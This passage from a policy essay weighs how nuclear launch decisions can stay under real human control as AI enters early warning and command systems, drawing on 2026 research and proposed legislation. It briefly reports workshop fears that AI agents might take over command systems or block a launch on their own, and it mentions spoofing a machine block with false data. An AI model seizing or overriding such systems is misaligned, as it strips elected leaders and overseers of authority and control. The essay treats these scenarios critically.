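A leader who gives only nominal approval can catch very few errors, because everything on the screen comes from the system that may be wrong. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) argue in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that people should act as a fail-safe for military AI, and that human control is a "procedural façade" when they lack the conditions to do so.

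Anonymous sources told +972 Magazine that software had raised an Israeli targeting division's output in Gaza from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each person marked by a system called Lavender, just to make sure the target was male. The system reportedly made errors in about 10% of cases. The sources are unnamed and describe a conventional war, but their accounts show how a real power to refuse can become a formality when an institution rewards speed.

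Independent assessors could do what the duty officers of 1979 did and notice that the sensors show no attack, but their checks take time. Supporters of AI in early warning expect it to give leaders more time. Amoroso and colleagues reply that someone must verify its output, which is slow when nobody can follow how the system reached its conclusion. If the AI saves three minutes and the check takes four, the leader has one minute less. The strong rating therefore depends on the country's submarines as well as its officers, because a leader can wait for the checks only if the submarines could still retaliate after an attack.

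Adding a second official who sees the same screen changes little. If each approver accepts 95% of false alarms and they decide independently, both will accept about 90% of them.

Engineers have to find any flaw in an automatic rule in advance, because nobody will look for it during an attack. Making the rule wait for nuclear explosions would give it a better trigger but would not add a human check.

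The bunker officers have useful evidence, because by then the missiles have either landed or not. They could still mistake a broken communications link for a destroyed capital.

### Answering for the launch and owning it

Nominal approval makes someone answerable, but being answerable can make that person worse at catching errors. Amoroso and colleagues note that an operator who overrides a system takes personal blame if the override goes wrong, while one who accepts bad advice can blame the AI. A leader with no independent information might likewise approve a launch to avoid blame. This pressure could be weaker in a nuclear case, since a leader who thinks a mistaken launch would destroy the country has a strong reason to refuse.

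A leader who has assessors, time and alternatives comes closest to being responsible for the launch, provided they also know where their information came from. Shanahan wants national leaders to understand what role, if any, AI played in the intelligence and recommendations they receive.

Requiring a second official to agree improves ownership a little. The leader has to give someone a reason for launching, the official can legally refuse, and both are answerable if they agree. However, the requirement doesn't help either of them understand the warning better.

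Under the automatic rule, the leader is responsible only for the earlier decision to set it, and a successor who leaves it running becomes responsible too. The bunker officers make a choice at the time, but they know little about who attacked or what retaliation could still achieve. They are identifiable and could account for their actions if a court or a public still existed to question them.

### Authority and voters

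A valid order from the right officeholder is formally authorized, no matter how little that person understood. This is true even in a dictatorship. In China, for example, only the Communist Party's general secretary, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, can order a launch, according to AI Frontiers.

The second official's consent is part of the authorization only if the law requires it; otherwise, a refusal is disobedience. The bunker officers need the leadership's earlier permission, because without it they would be seizing a power that belongs to someone else.

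The automatic rule is harder to classify. In *The Automation of Authority*, Phillips (2021) argues that autonomous weapons that begin hostilities with no human involved conflict with the just-war principle of proper authority, which reserves the decision to go to war for states and other political organizations. A launch rule is a less clear case because an elected leader chose it, so its entry in the table includes "probably".

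None of the arrangements gives voters much control. An elected leader with time, alternatives and independent advice makes most of the decision, though from options that planners wrote in secret. When the leader has only one screen and four minutes, unelected planners and programmers make most of it, and a second signature does not change that. A leader's automatic rule would give voters more control if the government published it and a legislature could repeal it. The bunker officers are unelected, and citizens may not know that these officers have the authority to launch.

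### Holding back

Nominal approval provides almost none of the conditions that favor a leader's restraint. The arrangement with independent assessors provides most of them but rates only "partial", because people with good alternatives still sometimes choose a nuclear strike, as the Iranian survey scenario showed. A second official can object, unless the leader picked that person for loyalty. The automatic rule includes only the restraint that the leader built into it.

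Bunker officers might refuse to fire, but a military may see refusal as a fault to correct. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 podcast, the former State Department arms control expert Chris McGuire says Russia has an automated system because it doesn't trust its people to use the weapon. He thinks the United States needs one less because American crews train extensively to carry out a valid order. If he is right, states most want to keep the crews that are least likely to refuse, and a state that fears refusal has the most reason to replace its crews with an automated system.

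### More people who can say no

Giving more people the power to refuse seems to help with both errors and restraint, but it also blocks justified orders. Suppose five people must all agree to a launch, and each has a 40% chance of refusing a mistaken order and a 5% chance of refusing a justified one. If they decide independently, only about 8% of mistaken orders get through, but 23% of justified orders fail. Military planners who want the weapons to work "always" would find that failure rate unacceptable.

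The gain also depends on each person taking the job seriously. If each of the five relies on the others and refuses a mistaken order only 10% of the time, 59% of mistaken orders get through. One careful person with a 40% chance of refusing would let through 60%, so the five together would be barely better than that one person. After a disaster, each of the five could also blame the others.

A state can reduce this dilution of responsibility by making each person responsible for a different judgment. Amoroso and colleagues want militaries to define who is responsible for what along the whole chain of command. In a nuclear case, warning officers could be responsible for judging whether the missiles are real, a second official for judging whether the order is valid and lawful, and the leader for deciding whether to respond.

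This division also reduces the conflict with lawful authority. An officer who reports that the missiles are not real gives the president better information without taking over the decision, as he would by blocking a valid order he disagreed with. The conflict is harder to resolve if the president hears that the warning is false and orders the launch anyway. Error-catching and restraint would then favor letting the officer refuse, while formal authorization would favor obedience unless the order was unlawful. Pranay Vaddi, a former National Security Council official, says nuclear-armed states have tried to ensure that no one person has to stop a false alarm alone. This protects more against an officer's mistake than against a president determined to launch.

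### Launching and blocking

A machine could also have the power to refuse. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose this for conventional weapons and call it "MinAI". Only people choose targets. If the weapon then unexpectedly detects something protected, such as a Red Cross symbol or surrendering soldiers, it aborts the strike and logs the event. Galliott and Scholz prefer this to a more ambitious machine that would judge whether each attack is ethically permissible, because such complex judgments create more chances for fatal errors.

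A nuclear version of the device might block a launch order unless satellites and radar both showed an attack. The error-catching reason supports using it, as long as its data did not pass through the system that raised the alarm. A mistaken block is also easier to correct than a mistaken launch if submarines can retaliate later. People who care about restraint should welcome the device too, because it would stop some launches without being able to start any.

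Another argument for human choice supports the same asymmetry. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons could follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. They still object to such weapons, because the law permits soldiers to kill legitimate targets but does not require them to. They cite George Orwell, who, while fighting in the Spanish Civil War, did not shoot an enemy running along a trench holding up his trousers. A weapon that always uses the full force the law allows leaves no room for such a choice. Their argument therefore counts against a machine that launches, but not against one that can only block a launch, since blocking takes away nobody's freedom to hold back.

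The responsibility reason also applies less strongly to blocking, because a blocked launch kills nobody directly. But if the block stopped a justified response and the enemy attacked again, people would want to know who built the device and who approved it.

The legitimacy reason may rule out letting a machine block a launch. If a president gives a valid order and a machine blocks it, whoever designed the machine has overruled an elected leader, much as a disobedient general would. The coded locks already on nuclear weapons, called permissive action links, do not raise this problem because they protect the president's authority by preventing others from launching without it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that these locks limit whether an individual can launch the weapons but not whether the military as a whole can.

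A law or presidential order would have to authorize any device that could block a president from using nuclear weapons, and a later government would have to be able to remove it. If the president could switch the device off during a crisis, it would serve only as a warning. Otherwise, an earlier decision would bind the current president, which is also the problem with automatic retaliation.

Official texts treat launching and blocking differently. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The bill, described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), does not appear to prevent a machine from blocking a launch. The 2026 American pledge, as the Arms Control Association quotes it, requires a human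 in the loop for decisions to "initiate or terminate" nuclear use. "Terminate" most naturally means ending a nuclear exchange that has begun, so software that halted one by itself would probably break the pledge. It is less clear whether the pledge also covers refusing to start one.

Enemies might also exploit a blocking device. Galliott and Scholz consider fighters who paint a Red Cross on a military target, and reply that the weapon would respond only to protected signs the planners had not already assessed. An enemy who could feed false "all clear" data to a nuclear block might disarm a state just before attacking it.

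A more extreme version came up at a 2025 workshop of 30 specialists. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), some participants feared that AI agents might take over the system, and someone raised the possibility that such an agent could also prevent a launch. That might save millions of lives, and people concerned only with errors and restraint might be grateful. But the agent would have no authority to prevent the launch, and nobody could be sure what it would do next.

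### If machines became better than people

The case for having humans catch errors would weaken if a machine became more accurate than any crew. A less accurate person may still be worth keeping if their mistakes have different causes from the machine's, as the earlier calculation with a second sensor showed. But if most human objections turned out to be wrong, the power to object would do more harm than good.

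The argument from restraint would weaken too, if its point is that people launch less readily. A consistently cautious model would satisfy someone who cares only about how many weapons explode, even if, like GPT-5.2 in Payne's games, it never expressed horror at them, but it would not satisfy Shany and Shereshevsky, who value a person's freedom to refuse on an impulse nobody foresaw.

Even with better machines, someone would still have to answer for a launch. The moral case for human ownership of the decision would also remain, but ownership would become harder in practice. If a warning system had been right 999 times out of 1,000, a sensible leader would almost always accept its conclusion. The leader's decision could then become nominal even though no one had taken away the power to make it.

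AI might also help a leader make a real decision. The New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* suggests that a decision-support tool could let a president compare the likely military effects and civilian harm of different options more carefully than is now possible in a few minutes. This would strengthen the president's ownership of the decision if the tool offered several options and the president understood them. Comparing options would not help the president determine whether the original warning was true.

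Legitimacy depends little on how well the decider performs. Phillips rejects the argument that autonomous weapons would make a defensive war disproportionate, and he thinks an impartial AI might notice peaceful alternatives more readily than people do, but he still worries about proper authority.

People who defend human decisions do not always separate these claims. Vaddi calls nuclear use "inherently a political decision" that draws on a president's own experiences and feelings. He also says this holds "until we see these agents be able to deal with that", so part of his case is a prediction about AI performance. Shanahan expects AI to match or beat people at more national security tasks but believes machines cannot replicate moral judgment. If he is wrong about moral judgment, his argument would be weaker, but the claim that only an elected president may give the order would not be affected.

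### What current proposals would secure

Several American proposals aim mainly to stop AI from launching alone. In September 2026 Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey urged President Trump to seek a commitment from Xi Jinping on human control. They wrote that "AI should never launch a nuclear weapon by itself", according to The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026). Such a commitment protects formal authorization and answerability. It would forbid the automatic rule in the worked case but allow nominal final approval. The Senate committee's ban has much the same effect, unless courts or officials read "decision to initiate" broadly enough to cover an AI that recommends the strike.

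Other parts of the Senate draft would do more to catch errors. Covered weapons and military AI systems would have to give the people controlling them adequate monitoring data and a way to intervene. The Pentagon would also have to track failures and near misses, which NORAD did not do for its computer errors before June 1980. However, the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding by two-thirds for the office that is supposed to test these systems.

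Some proposals would also restrict what the AI may tell a leader. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) calls for a ban on AI systems making launch decisions "regardless of human oversight", and for a ban or tight limits on AI advice about nuclear strategy. Under those rules, the leader's approval would not excuse presenting the leader with a single AI-generated recommendation. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand has introduced a bill to ban AI from nuclear targeting, but the Senate committee left it out of its draft.

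Limiting AI's role in targeting helps preserve human restraint, because officials have often exercised restraint by keeping nuclear options off the list. It also leaves more of the decision to people who can take responsibility for it. But it might deprive a president of useful analysis. McGuire thinks AI has to be used throughout nuclear command and control, but that only the president should decide to use the weapons.

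*Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) proposes automated "firebreaks" that would stop any step toward nuclear use that lacked human approval, and keeping AI warning software physically disconnected from launch authority. The Federation of American Scientists similarly recommends keeping AI out of launch authority. Although a firebreak is a machine block, it raises no problem of legitimacy, because human approval lifts it. For the same reason, it would not stop a launch that a misled leader had approved.

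In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, Shanahan (2026) thinks the most consequential danger may be AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true". He had earlier proposed that US leaders require disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment behind a nuclear option. Disclosure takes little effort and would help leaders take responsibility for their decisions, but it does not reveal whether the assessment is wrong. Amoroso and colleagues would go further, with displays that slow operators down before high-stakes judgments and training to question the system. Both measures help catch errors, but they need time that a launch-on-warning case may not provide.

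Democratic control gets less attention. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) calls for military officials to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, and for independent auditors to check their safeguards. Voters would gain some control if governments published the results. Confidential reports to other governments might reduce the risk of miscalculation, but citizens would learn nothing from them.

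Kimball also wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. This would do more for error-catching, ownership and restraint than any of the other proposals, because it gives people time to check the warning, understand the choice and consider alternatives. A state with submarines at sea could make this change without altering who has the authority to launch. The Federation of American Scientists recommends comparing AI with changes in doctrine before adopting AI to gain decision time, and Lin wants states to judge AI's risks as part of their wider nuclear posture.
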